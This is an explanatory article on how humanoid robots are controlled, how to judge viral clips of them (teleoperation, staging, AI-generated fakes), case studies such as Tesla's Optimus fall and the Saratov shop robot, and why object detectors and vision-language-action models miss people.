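# Humanoid robots around people: unexpected behaviour and what staged demonstrations can show

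## What a humanoid robot is and what controls its movements

A humanoid robot is a machine with a torso, arms and usually two legs, built to roughly human proportions so that it can work in rooms and use tools designed for people. Some machines sold as humanoids roll on wheels instead. Most humanoids balance actively, which means that motors in their legs constantly make small corrections, and the robot falls over without them. A program called the controller, or policy, determines the robot's movements by turning sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers used to write controllers line by line, but now the controller is often a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on recorded examples or from practice in simulation.

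Humanoids have become numerous only recently. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the recording of training data, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Counterpoint later counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and attributed most of the growth to parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). More than 300 robots from the Chinese maker AgiBot began regular service at an indoor theme park in Zhuhai on 24 September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026).

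Shipment figures overstate how many humanoids do useful work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working, with most of the rest bought for entertainment. Some commercial deployments are also very small. The American maker Agility Robotics had three robots at its flagship customer and reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026. Home use is further behind. Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026) notes that NEO, the home humanoid that 1X offers at that price, still needs human help. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that Figure, a Californian competitor, tested its robots in 30 homes that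 were new to them, and they completed 56% of the household tasks.

### From camera to motor: handing over a cup

AgiBot's robots give tea ceremony demonstrations in the Zhuhai park, as a photograph in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) shows. If a visitor holds out a hand, the robot needs several layers of hardware and software to put a cup of tea into it, and each layer can fail separately.

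Control of a humanoid robot's movements starts with its sensors. Cameras supply images, joint sensors measure the angle and speed of every joint, and motion sensors in the body measure tilt and acceleration. Engineers call the robot's measurements of its own body proprioception. Some robots have additional sensors in their hands. The robot in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams.

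Recognition turns the images into information the robot can use, such as the label "hand" and a position in space. If a robot responds wrongly to a visitor's hand, several causes can look the same to an observer. The program may detect the hand but label it wrongly, which is called misclassification, or it may not detect the hand at all. The robot may also be running a routine that doesn't use the camera. Many recent robots have no separate recognition program. Figure's network, for example, converts sensor readings directly into joint movements, so there may be no list of labelled objects for an investigator to inspect afterwards.

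Next, the robot needs an action to carry out, which can come from a stored script, a person steering from a distance or a neural network. The network may be a language model, of the kind behind chatbots, that drafts a plan or picks from a menu of ready-made movements. It may also be a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The company Figure splits this work between two networks. The slow one interprets the scene and the instruction and passes on a goal encoded as numbers, in effect "give the cup to the visitor". The faster one combines that goal with the sensor readings and produces target angles for all the joints 200 times a second (200 Hz). Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* gives a rate of about 7 to 9 Hz for the slow network in the company's earlier model.

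A balance and motion controller then makes the body follow those targets without toppling. Stretching out an arm with a cup shifts the robot's weight forward, and the hips and ankles have to compensate within milliseconds. Figure trained its balance network on more than 1,000 hours of human movement data and in simulation. The network takes in joint states and body motion, but no images, and outputs motor commands 1,000 times a second. It is the robot's fastest layer, and its only information about who is standing in front of the robot comes from the targets set by the slower layers.

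At the bottom are the motors. A common arrangement, which *RAPID* (2026) describes, is a proportional-derivative controller, a simple rule that makes each joint behave like a damped spring:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

The further the joint is from its target, the harder the motor turns it, and this rule does not account for whether a person is in the way.

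Rates differ considerably between robots. *WB-WAM* (2026) runs on a Unitree G1, a popular small Chinese humanoid. In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025), a person in virtual reality chooses the actions in place of the network.

| System | Choice of action | Balance and motion | Motor level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Slow goal network, then joint targets at 200 Hz | 1,000 Hz | Commands at 1,000 Hz |
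| *WB-WAM* | Movement targets at 20 Hz, replanned about once a second | 50 Hz | Commands at 500 Hz |
| *RAPID* | Target positions for base, torso, head and hands | Joint targets at 50 Hz | Torques at 1,000 Hz |
| *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* | Human operator's commands at 20 Hz | 100 Hz | — |

How often the robot replans matters more to a bystander than how often its motors are updated. The network in *WB-WAM* predicts 32 steps of movement from one camera image, and the robot carries out the first 20, which takes one second, before the network receives a new image. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers more than a metre in that second.

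One reason for keeping the layers separate is speed. *SWAP* (2026), a system for steering a humanoid around obstacles, plans with a diffusion model, which refines its output over many rounds and is too slow for the 30 to 50 Hz that joint control needs. A single network would also have to learn to avoid collisions and stay upright at the same time, and these aims conflict. The drawback of separate layers is that the body does not move exactly as the upper layer planned, so the cup may end up slightly away from its planned position. *HWAM* (2026) aims to reduce this error. Not all systems use separate layers. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one, SENTINEL, that turns a verbal instruction and the robot's joint readings directly into low-level actions.

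The robot must still hand over the cup. *R2HandoverSim* (2026), a simulated benchmark for this task, sets five conditions for success: a collision-free path exists, the object arrives near the receiver's hand, the grip holds, the robot's fingers leave free the part the receiver wants to take, and the robot does not touch the hand on the way. The robot must then judge when to let go, but a hand that brushes the cup from below and a hand that grips it firmly can produce the same force reading at the robot's wrist. In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Li, Shao and Hsu (2026) distinguish the two by having the gripper make small movements up and down. An incidental touch resists in only one direction, while a firm grasp resists in both. The program re-estimates the contact 200 times a second from the latest 200 readings. It opens the gripper once it calculates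 with 99% confidence that the person can carry half the object's weight and can push with half a newton either way. In tests with 12 people and 30 rigid objects, the method succeeded in 97.5% of handovers, well above two simpler methods, though a strong sideways push can still cause the program to make errors.

All these figures hold for conditions like those in which the developers trained and tested the controllers. A learned controller can produce almost any movement in a situation unlike its training data, such as when the floor is unfamiliar or a child is hanging on the robot's arm. Engineers call such situations out-of-distribution.

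### Scripted, remotely operated and autonomous control

The mode of control depends on what the action-choosing layer uses. In scripted control, it uses a stored sequence of movements, which the robot plays back regardless of who is nearby. The balance controller still corrects for a bump in the floor, but if the visitor stands half a metre to the left of the expected spot, the arm extends the cup to the usual place. Figure wrote that most humanoid systems replay movements planned in advance, with limited feedback. Figure sells the alternative and has an interest in the contrast, but its description fits the dances and acrobatics common in humanoid footage.

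In remote operation, or teleoperation, a person at a distance steers some of the robot's movements, but seldom all of them. In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, the operator sends head movements, hand positions and a walking speed from a workstation, and a learned controller on the robot works out how to move the legs and stay upright. If that robot stumbles into someone, the operator may have steered badly or the controller may have failed to keep it balanced, and knowing that the robot was remotely operated is not enough to tell which.

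In autonomous control, a program chooses the robot's movements as they happen. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes a robot that is told to clean up a spill, interprets the kitchen in front of it and makes a plan on the spot. Autonomous robots can still rely on a lot of human preparation. In 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than any human has, but it followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane with a support crew behind it.

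One robot can pass through all three modes within a minute. 1X's *NEO* page advertises a robot that works autonomously by default, but a company employee can guide it through chores it has not learned, and the owner can pilot it with a phone app and a virtual reality headset. The employees also wear virtual reality headsets and work at times the owner schedules, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. A humanoid with these options could walk to the kitchen by itself, pick up an awkward cup under an operator's guidance and finish by playing back a stored bow. Mode therefore describes a moment in a clip rather than the robot itself, and makers often don't disclose it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten promotional videos and found that five included no statement about the mode.

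### Why a walking robot differs from a factory arm

An industrial arm bolted to the floor can reach only a fixed volume of space. Barez explains that factory safety depends on this limit, because engineers can map the arm's path and put a cage or a laser tripwire around it. If a person crosses that boundary, the arm stops, and a stopped arm is normally harmless.

A humanoid has no such boundary, because it walks, and it is harder to stop. Standing still is an active safe state for a two-legged robot, meaning it lasts only while the robot keeps powering and controlling itself. An emergency stop, the command that overrides all others to bring a machine to a safe state, cannot simply cut the power, because the robot would then fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

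Wheeled warehouse robots also move among people, but their approach to safety only partly suits humanoids. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at Agility Robotics, explained the difference at a trade show covered by Tech Briefs (2025). Wheeled robots stay safe by monitoring distances and stopping before anyone touches them. A humanoid has to touch things to be useful, and one that stopped whenever a hand came near could never deliver a cup. Wise said that no humanoid on the market was "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people even without handling the same objects, and Agility showed its own robot, Digit, in a confined area. ISO 25785-1, an international standard for robots that must balance actively, was still in development at the time. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that safety standards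 generally lagged behind the technology.

### Hazard, risk and two kinds of footage

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Weight and speed are hazards that a buyer can read off a specification sheet. 1X lists NEO at 66 pounds (30 kilograms), with hands that can move at 8 metres a second, and Unitree's larger H2 stands 1.8 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms. The risk depends on how often the robot falls or swings an arm unexpectedly, how close people stand and how soft the machine is where it hits them.

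Estimating the likelihood of an incident requires a count of incidents, which should include near misses (events that could have injured someone but did not). It also requires the exposure, meaning the hours, encounters or trials in which an incident could have occurred, and a clip almost never includes this. A robot that knocks a cup from a visitor's hand on its first afternoon in a shop presents the same hazard as one that does so after a year of daily service, but the two events imply very different rates.

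What footage of a robot can show depends partly on why it was filmed. An accidental recording captures something nobody arranged for the camera, such as a fall caught by a shop's security camera. A staged demonstration is arranged for an audience or a camera, whether or not anyone discloses this, and it can still be genuine. Figure filmed its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, a sequence of 61 actions that the company says involved no human intervention. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company had published neither an error rate nor the number of attempts behind the footage, that the dishes were plastic and that the robot might fail in a different kitchen. If Figure's account is accurate, the film is an existence proof, meaning that it shows the robot can do the task but not how often it succeeds.

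Accidental recordings are selective too, because people share the clip of a robot falling and not the uneventful hours before it. A recording can also be both staged and accidental, for example when a robot in a rehearsed street show hits a spectator without anyone having planned it.

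## Checking what a clip shows and who was controlling the robot

Six checks can establish what a clip shows and who was controlling the robot. Doing them in order saves effort, because if the robot is animated, there is no need to check who was controlling it.

### The checks in order

Checking a clip starts with finding the earliest upload and its date, because people who repost a clip often drop the original caption, including any label that marks it as fiction. A reverse image search, which looks for copies of a still frame online, can lead to the original, as can a watermark or account name in the picture. The event cannot have happened after the earliest upload, but it may have happened years before. In July 2024 a video of a robot restocking shelves spread on X with the claim that the shop was in Toronto and that the robot's remote operator earned $3.75 an hour. Annie Lab's *Misleading*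 (2024) found that the clip did show a remotely operated robot, but that it was four years old and filmed in a Tokyo shop, with the operator in an office more than 7 kilometres away.

The next check is whether a camera recorded the scene, because the robot may be an animation, a computer-generated figure laid over a filmed actor, or the output of an AI video generator. A fake may contain visible errors, such as an object that vanishes between frames, a solid body that passes through another or lettering that changes shape. Several such errors are good evidence of fabrication, but finding none proves little, since a skilled animator avoids them and a blurred copy hides them. A second recording, shot from another angle by someone unconnected with whoever made the first, is better evidence that the event took place.

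Editing can mislead even when the scene is real. Every cut may hide a failed attempt or a person putting the objects back in place. An unbroken shot removes that doubt but leaves open how many earlier takes failed. Playback speed matters too, and some makers disclose it. Google promised "real-time footage" in a July 2026 video of robots running its Gemini Robotics 2 model, according to Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'*. If the maker gives no speed, a falling object can supply one. Leaving air resistance aside, an object that starts from rest falls a height h in a time

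t = √(2h / g)

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A bottle that slides off a 75-centimetre table therefore reaches the floor in about 0.39 seconds. If it takes half that time on screen, someone has doubled the speed of the footage. The energy of a moving leg rises with the square of its speed, so a kick in that footage would appear to carry four times the energy it really had.

The hardest thing to tell from a clip is who was controlling the robot. The operator is occasionally visible but more often out of shot. In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of the company's humanoid, Optimus, folding a shirt. Viewers noticed a human hand repeatedly entering the frame, which Quartz took as clear proof that a person was operating the robot. At the launch of 1X's NEO, a person off to the side steered the robot, although the company presented it as ready for consumers,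 according to the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask*.

Indirect signs of remote operation are weaker evidence. *Neighborhood PR Bots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, infers that a human operates "Jake the Rizzbot", a robot that talks to people on the streets of Austin, because its remarks fit the passers-by so accurately. Software that combines a camera with a language model can now produce such remarks too, so the inference is less reliable than it looks. Another sign is a gesture that makes sense for an operator but not for the robot, which became the main evidence in the case of Tesla's falling robot, discussed below.

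A robot running a script may repeat a movement identically, or continue it after the person in front has stepped away. A person and a script can also share control, for example when someone nearby presses a button to start a stored kick. Viewers can also look for a tether (a cable or overhead strap attached to the robot). A cable may carry power or commands, and if a strap bears some of the robot's weight, the clip does not show the robot balancing unaided.

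A clip seldom shows who was controlling the robot, so a default assumption is useful. Jeremy Hsu's guide to humanoid robot videos, which Ars Technica published in June 2026, passes on researchers' advice to assume remote operation unless told otherwise. This puts the burden on the maker, who knows the answer and can easily state it. Gizmodo's *Robot Makers Try to Reassure Public They're Legit* describes how companies began adding notices such as "no teleoperation" to their clips after the shirt-folding video. Such a notice covers only the clip it comes with, and its wording can leave room for other kinds of human control. "No teleoperation" could still apply to a scripted routine, and "autonomous" may refer to the robot's balance and not to its choice of action.

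Asking who gains from the clip helps to weigh the other answers, but a motive alone proves nothing. In an earlier Russian story, a robot called Promobot supposedly escaped its handlers and blocked traffic on a suburban street. BGR's *That runaway Russian robot was probably a PR stunt* judged that someone had fabricated the incident for publicity, partly because it was so well suited to going viral. The suspicion is reasonable, but real accidents can be just as entertaining. Some clips openly made for commercial reasons also still show what the robot did. This may be true of the staged test in which a chatbot-driven robot fired a BB gun.

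The last check is confirmation by someone with direct knowledge. The maker can identify the model and read its logs, the venue can confirm the time and place, and an injured person can say whether the robot made contact and how hard. A statement that damages the speaker is usually more credible than one that brings in customers. Confirming that an event happened does not establish its cause, though news reports often merge the two.

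### Animations and parodies passed off as attacks

In spring 2023, fact-checkers traced three sets of viral robot footage to film-makers who had openly explained how they made it. The first check was enough to identify the footage in each case.

In a video that looks like warehouse security footage, a box drops off a conveyor belt, and a robot smashes the belt until sparks fly, then throws a box at a worker. An Instagram post of 8 May 2023 presented this as a real attack. O'Rourke (2023), in the PolitiFact fact-check *Are we seeing a machine uprising?*, used a TikTok account name visible in the picture to find the original, which was more than 15 months old. The account belonged to Luke Pilgrim, co-owner of Sozo Bear Films, a company in Georgia that makes science fiction and horror shorts. When a commenter asked about the animation, the account replied that the company had made it in the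 animation program Blender.

Another clip, which spread on 3 May 2023, seems to show a robot shooting at targets and taking blows from its handlers. According to Snopes, the Los Angeles production company Corridor Digital had posted it in October 2019 under the title "New Robot Makes Soldiers Obsolete". A man in a costume performed the scenes, and the company then replaced him with computer-generated imagery. A few days after posting the clip, the company posted a second video showing how it was made.

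Corridor's footage also appeared in a Facebook video, shared nearly 5,000 times, in which a woman says that four military robots in a Japanese laboratory shot and killed 29 people. In *Video of robot attacking people is computer-generated parody*, also for PolitiFact, Czopek (2023) identified the images as Corridor's parodies of robots from the American company Boston Dynamics. Identifying the images did not disprove the woman's claim, because anyone can illustrate a real event with borrowed footage.

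Czopek therefore checked the claim separately. The speaker, who studies UFOs, had told the story at an expo in February 2018, credited it to an anonymous former marine, and named neither the victims nor the laboratory. Czopek found no reputable news report of the deaths, and an official at the Japanese ministry responsible for robotics told Reuters that the story had no basis as far as the ministry knew. The lack of records is strong evidence against the story because 29 deaths at one workplace would leave many. It would be much weaker evidence against a claim that a robot had bruised one visitor.

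### AI-made soldiers and a kitchen robot that did not exist

The "robot soldier" videos that circulated in February 2026 were made with AI instead of the actor and animators Corridor had needed. The first is 48 seconds long and shows a dozen humanoids with machine guns on a shooting range below snow-covered mountains. People on X described it as a Chinese military drill or a test by Unitree, and one such post drew more than 1.5 million views.

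In *Fact check*, for the German broadcaster DW, Steinwehr (2026) used a reverse image search to find a sharper copy of the clip and examined it frame by frame. Two seconds after one robot reloads its rifle, the magazine has vanished. A man's hand merges with the radio he is holding, and one robot passes through a stack of sandbags. The lettering on the robots' chests appears and disappears, and it only partly resembles Unitree's name. Philipp Cachee, an expert in forensic ballistics, noticed that the guns eject no cartridge cases in at least two places and that one robot loads an empty magazine, errors that most viewers would miss.

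The uploads provided more direct evidence. On Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, the clip was labelled as AI-generated. A second video, with armed humanoids among ruined houses, had a watermark that led to the same Bilibili user, who had described it as AI-generated entertainment. Someone later added a logo and captions to make it look like a Chinese state television report, but the logo was missing some characters. Unitree did not answer DW's questions before publication. Steinwehr concluded that the videos were fake, but noted that tests with armed robots could still be under way.

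In June 2026, Qualia, a small robotics software company that Google DeepMind had chosen for a European partner programme, posted a more polished fake video. In it, a humanoid walks into a kitchen and washes dishes. In the caption, the company said it trained models to make a robot work "on the floor, not in a demo". Tangermann reports in *Google DeepMind Partner Posts Video of Fake Humanoid Robot* that the movements were so lifelike that critics immediately suspected AI or some other trick.

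A reply from the company's founder, Fabian Kerj, confirmed the suspicions. He wrote that the humanoid was not a real robot and that Qualia built training infrastructure, not hardware, then added "Got your attention tho" with a grinning emoji. There is little reason to doubt the admission, since it exposed his company to ridicule. He did not explain in the reply how Qualia made the images. A viewer who looked up what the company sold would have had reason to doubt that the robot was real before Kerj replied, because the caption named no robot and Qualia did not make any. Qualia did have a connection to Google DeepMind, but that was not evidence that the robot was real.

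### Tesla's falling Optimus

Tesla's Optimus robot fell over at an event called "Autonomy Visualized" in Miami in December 2025, and people disagree about who was controlling it. A visitor's video of the fall appeared on Reddit. The robot was handing out water bottles when it knocked some off the table. It then raised both hands to its head and fell backwards.

Electrek's *Tesla Optimus robot takes a suspicious tumble in new demo* (2025) argues that the robot was copying an operator who had pulled off a virtual reality headset. The robot's hands close as if gripping something at its face, although it was wearing nothing there. But Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (2025) calls the cause of the fall unknown. Tesla did not immediately reply to a request for comment for that article.

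Tesla's record makes Electrek's reading more plausible. At the company's robotaxi event in 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. People were apparently controlling some of the robots remotely, which Tesla had not advertised. At least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it.

Remote operation is likely but not certain, because other explanations also fit the gesture. Tesla has trained its robots using workers in motion-capture suits and headsets, so a network trained on those recordings might have learned the gesture along with the task. The robot may also have raised its arms while trying to regain its balance. No direct evidence supports either explanation.

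An operator removing a headset would not fully explain the fall. Many remotely operated humanoids have a separate balance controller. If Optimus does too, the operator may have caused the strange gesture while the controller failed to keep the robot balanced.

Critics contrast the fall with Musk's assurance that Optimus was "AI, not tele-operated". Musk wrote this in October 2025, about two months before the fall, in reply to a clip of the robot practising martial arts. In an earnings call the same month, he said nobody had been controlling an Optimus that sparred with the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere. Neither remark was about the robot in Miami, so both could be true even if an operator was controlling that robot as it handed out water. Electrek overstates the evidence when it writes that nothing at the Miami event was autonomous. One robot's gesture cannot show how Tesla ran the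 rest of the demonstration, or even how much of that robot's movement the operator controlled.

### The shop robot in Saratov

The clip from Volga Store, an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov, is harder to judge because nearly every check gives only a partial answer. The shop uses a humanoid, which staff call Syoma, as a "technical consultant" and an attraction. Jutarnji list's *Robot u trgovini pokušao udariti kupca koji ga je gurnuo* (2026) dates the event to 31 August 2026 and the release of the security recording to the next day. Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* traces what is probably the original upload to the shop's Instagram account.

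The recording shows a customer offering the robot his hand. It does not respond, and he pushes its shoulder. Someone in a black shirt, apparently an employee, then seems to touch the robot's back. The robot takes up a fighting stance and kicks several times towards the customer. One of its feet lands on the counter, and it nearly topples before two men grab it. The customer dodged and the robot did not hit him, according to *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026), a report by the Beijing newspaper 新京报. Nobody reported an injury.

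Anything beyond this is inference, including many viewers' impression that the robot was retaliating. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal points out that the video does not prove that the robot decided to hit back, since a program, a stored movement, a remote operator or a mixture of these could have produced the kicks. The table lists the main explanations, more than one of which could be true.

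| Explanation | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The push set off a fault or an unexpected reaction | The kicks began seconds after the push, and the shop said the robot lost control | Which part failed, and why the result looked like fighting |
| An employee started a stored fighting routine | Tom's Guide noticed the touch on the robot's back just before the kicks | Whether there was a button, and whether anyone meant to press it |
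| A remote operator made the robot kick | A social media user claimed this | No report identifies an operator |
| The shop staged the scene as advertising | The shop posted the clip and runs comic videos of the same robot | Whether the robot did more than the staff had planned |
| AI generated the footage | Some viewers said so | Tom's Guide doubts it, and the shop describes a real event |

A stored routine would explain the martial arts style. Several outlets guess that Syoma is a Unitree G1, and Unitree promotes its robots' martial arts skills. But Jutarnji list reported on 7 September that nobody had publicly identified the maker, the model or the control system.

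The case that the clip is an advertisement rests largely on how little a woman behind the counter reacts. Jin (2026), in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, an article on a Russian technology site, takes her calm as a hint of staging, and Tom's Guide calls it the only real evidence of an advertisement. This is weak evidence, because she may have seen the robot's routines many times or not realised that anything was wrong. The shop uploaded the clip itself, which has also raised suspicion, as Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) reports from Slovenia. But a shop normally owns its security footage, and it could just as easily publish a real accident that made it famous. According to Tom's Guide, none of the shop's earlier comic clips used a security camera, which could mean that this one shows a genuine accident or that the shop was trying a new format.

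The first reports, on 2 and 3 September, said that the shop had not commented. By 7 September, Jutarnji list was quoting a statement in which the shop said that Syoma had unexpectedly lost control and seemed to attack a customer. The shop said that the cause was unclear, joked that the robot was undergoing an "emotional" restart, and suggested that the customer had left with a fright and perhaps a new iPhone. The statement supports the claim that something happened in the shop, but it comes from the party that gained most from the attention and reads partly as an advertisement.

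Some accounts left out these uncertainties. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, states that the robot "unexpectedly attacked a customer" with kicks and punches. The entry carries an AI-generated label and a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. It treats the robot as an AI system on the grounds that autonomy is "implied by its humanoid form and behavior". But a human shape is not evidence of autonomy, since a remotely operated robot can have the same shape. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database would count this clip as an established attack by an autonomous machine.

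The pictures published with the reports caused further confusion. Jin's article uses an image from the AI program Grok, and *Push a robot, get a kick?*, in the Indian magazine Open, also has an AI-generated picture. Both credit their images correctly, but a reader who sees only the picture on social media could mistake it for a still from the recording, or notice its flaws and conclude that the recording is fake.

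### The risk of dismissing real accidents

Habitual suspicion can lead people to dismiss real accidents. Shortly before the Optimus fall, a Russian robot called AIdol fell over on stage at its public debut in Moscow. Futurism wrote that the scene felt so perfectly planned that it might have been a performance mocking the enthusiasm for humanoids. It also gave good reasons to think the fall was real, including a named venue, a city news agency's photographs of the robot and coverage by a Russian news outlet. The organisers then confirmed the failure and blamed calibration and lighting, according to Popular Science. Their explanation may be self-serving, but a company has little to gain from pretending that its robot fell over at its own launch.

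The advice to assume remote operation carries a similar danger if people treat it as a finding. It is a starting assumption, meant to stop viewers from crediting a robot with abilities or intentions that a person may have supplied. An accident may have taken place whoever was in control, so someone who hears "it was only a man with a headset" and stops asking questions is misusing the advice.

A remotely operated robot can still injure people. It has the same weight, motors and reach as an autonomous one, and its operator may see the surroundings poorly or react late. Spectators at a staged show can also be hurt. A few weeks before the Saratov clip, a robot giving a martial arts show in a botanical garden in Urumqi, in western China, accidentally hit a child in the stomach with a roundhouse kick, according to Monitor.

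The safety lessons of the Saratov clip should likewise be separated from the question of who was controlling the robot. Even if the shop arranged the scene, its staff struggled to hold a kicking robot within reach of a customer. That may have been a near miss, and a shop with a similar robot has reason to keep customers further away and ensure staff can stop it, whoever is in control. The claim that AI attacked a man does depend on who was in control, and neither the recording nor the shop's statement supports it.

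## When the robot fails to recognise a person or an object

As with the visitor's hand at the tea ceremony, a dancing robot whose arm hits a spectator may have labelled the person wrongly (misclassification), failed to detect them or followed a routine that never used the camera. People often say that the robot failed to see the spectator. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026), an article on robot injuries in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, 人民日报, notes that footage alone rarely shows whether a machine missed a person or received a wrong command, and that each possibility needs a different investigation.

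| Failure | What the robot's records would show | What would make a repeat less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A region drawn around the person, with another object's label | More varied training images, or a rule to avoid every obstacle whatever its label |
| No detection | A working camera, but no region around the person | A lower threshold, better camera positions or a second type of sensor |
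| No recognition in use | A stored movement or an operator's command, with no camera data feeding into it | More distance, a barrier, or a sensor check before each large movement |

A robot can fail to recognise an obstacle because someone has turned off its sensors, and better recognition software would not help in that case. At a technology fair in Shenzhen in November 2016, a non-humanoid robot drove into a glass booth, and a falling pane cut a visitor's ankle. The organisers said a staff member had pressed "forward" instead of "back". According to 人民日报, the manufacturer added that the robot's face cover was open at the time, which disabled its obstacle sensors.

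### How a detector finds a person

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of the things in it, each with a position and a label. The image is a grid of numbers, with three for each pixel giving the amounts of red, green and blue. A neural network processes this grid in layers. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to larger patterns such as a limb or a wheel.

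In a common design, the network then proposes candidate regions, which are rectangles that might contain an object. There can be thousands, most of them covering floor or wall and many covering the same person. For each region, the network calculates a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for every label it has learned. A region around a visitor reaching for a cup might score 0.85 for "person" and 0.06 for "chair". These scores are not reliable probabilities, so detections that score 0.9 may be correct much less than 90% of the time.

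The program next discards every region whose best score is below a threshold, such as 0.5. To remove duplicates, it keeps only the higher-scoring region when two with the same label overlap heavily. The rest of the robot's software receives only the list that remains. With a threshold of 0.5, a visitor whose region scored 0.49 would not be on that list, so the software that plans the arm's path would have no information about them.

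With a lower threshold, the robot detects more people but also raises more false alarms. The invented figures below describe a shop robot whose camera produces 1,000 regions with a person and 50,000 without one in a single afternoon.

| Threshold | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4,000 |

No threshold prevents both missed people and false alarms, because the scores overlap. A coat on a stand may score 0.4 for "person" and a crouching child 0.3, so any threshold low enough to include the child also includes the coat. Only a better detector or another sensor can separate them. A robot waiter that halts for every coat can't do its job, and a show robot that halts halfway through a spin may fall over. Developers therefore have a commercial reason, and sometimes a safety reason, to set the threshold higher than a bystander would like.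 They can reduce this problem by making the robot slow down at a low score and stop only at a high one. Many programs also wait until a person has appeared in several frames before the robot reacts, which removes brief false alarms but delays its response to a real person.

Some conditions lower the confidence score that a detector gives a real person. A detector can assign only the labels it was trained on, so a person in a mascot costume or behind a large parcel may get the wrong label or none. People who crouch or lie down look unlike the standing figures that are most common in many training sets. A table can hide half of a person's body. Dim or flashing stage lights degrade the image, and the robot's own spinning blurs it.

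Small children are hard to detect for several of these reasons. They cover fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, they change direction quickly, and close to the robot they may stand below the view of a camera in its head. If a child stands directly in front of a parent, the two regions overlap, and the program may delete the child's region as a duplicate. In *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026), from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), the engineer Zhou Di warned that children dart about and crowds easily block a robot's sensors, so organisers cannot rely entirely on the robot to recognise danger.

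In July 2016, a 300-pound (136-kilogram) security robot, not a humanoid, struck and partly ran over a 16-month-old at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The child was not seriously injured. Chain Store Age's *Retail robot has accident at mall* notes that accounts of how the accident happened differed, so it does not prove that the robot failed to detect the child.

Recognition errors do the most harm when a robot must grab some things and avoid others. A robot that stops for every obstacle will stop for a man even if it labels him a box. In November 2023, an industrial arm that lifted boxes of peppers at a vegetable-packing site in South Korea seized a man who was inspecting it and fatally crushed him against a conveyor belt. The news agency Yonhap reported that the machine had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box. A humanoid that unloads boxes beside people would need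 to make the same distinction.

### Errors that involve no label

A vision-language-action model can output a dangerous movement without labelling anything in the camera image. It divides the image into small patches, then converts the patches and the words of the instruction into rows of numbers. A network turns these numbers into a movement, such as the next second of positions for a hand. During training, developers adjust the network until its movements resemble those of human demonstrators in similar scenes, which doesn't require labelling any people in those scenes.

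A model might be trained on 1,000 recorded handovers of a cup, none of which shows a child reaching across from the side. When a child does so in a real shop, the numbers for a few image patches change, but the model has no examples that connect this change with stopping. The arm may keep moving even though the model has not misidentified the child as something else.

The model may also have learned a shortcut. If the cup stood in nearly the same place in every recording, reaching towards that place was always correct, so the model could score well in training while making little use of the image.

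An investigator can test for this without a list of labels by running the recorded images through the model twice, once unaltered and once with the child painted out. If the two outputs are nearly the same, the child's presence had little effect on the movement. The test requires the original images and the exact version of the model, which usually only the maker or operator has.

Two experiments from 2025 measured how much such models depend on familiar conditions. Both modified LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a single robot arm moves household objects. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Models that succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at the standard tasks fell to 0% on the altered ones. Some still made the grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated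 item, and their movements stayed the same when the instruction was gibberish. This behaviour is consistent with having memorised movements instead of learning to find the object.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), by Fei and colleagues, varied seven conditions separately, including lighting, background, camera position and the arm's starting posture. Modest changes cut the success rate from 95% to below 30% in the worst cases. Changes to camera position and starting posture were among the most damaging. This is a concern for humanoids because their cameras move as the body sways and turns, and they seldom start a task from exactly the same posture twice.

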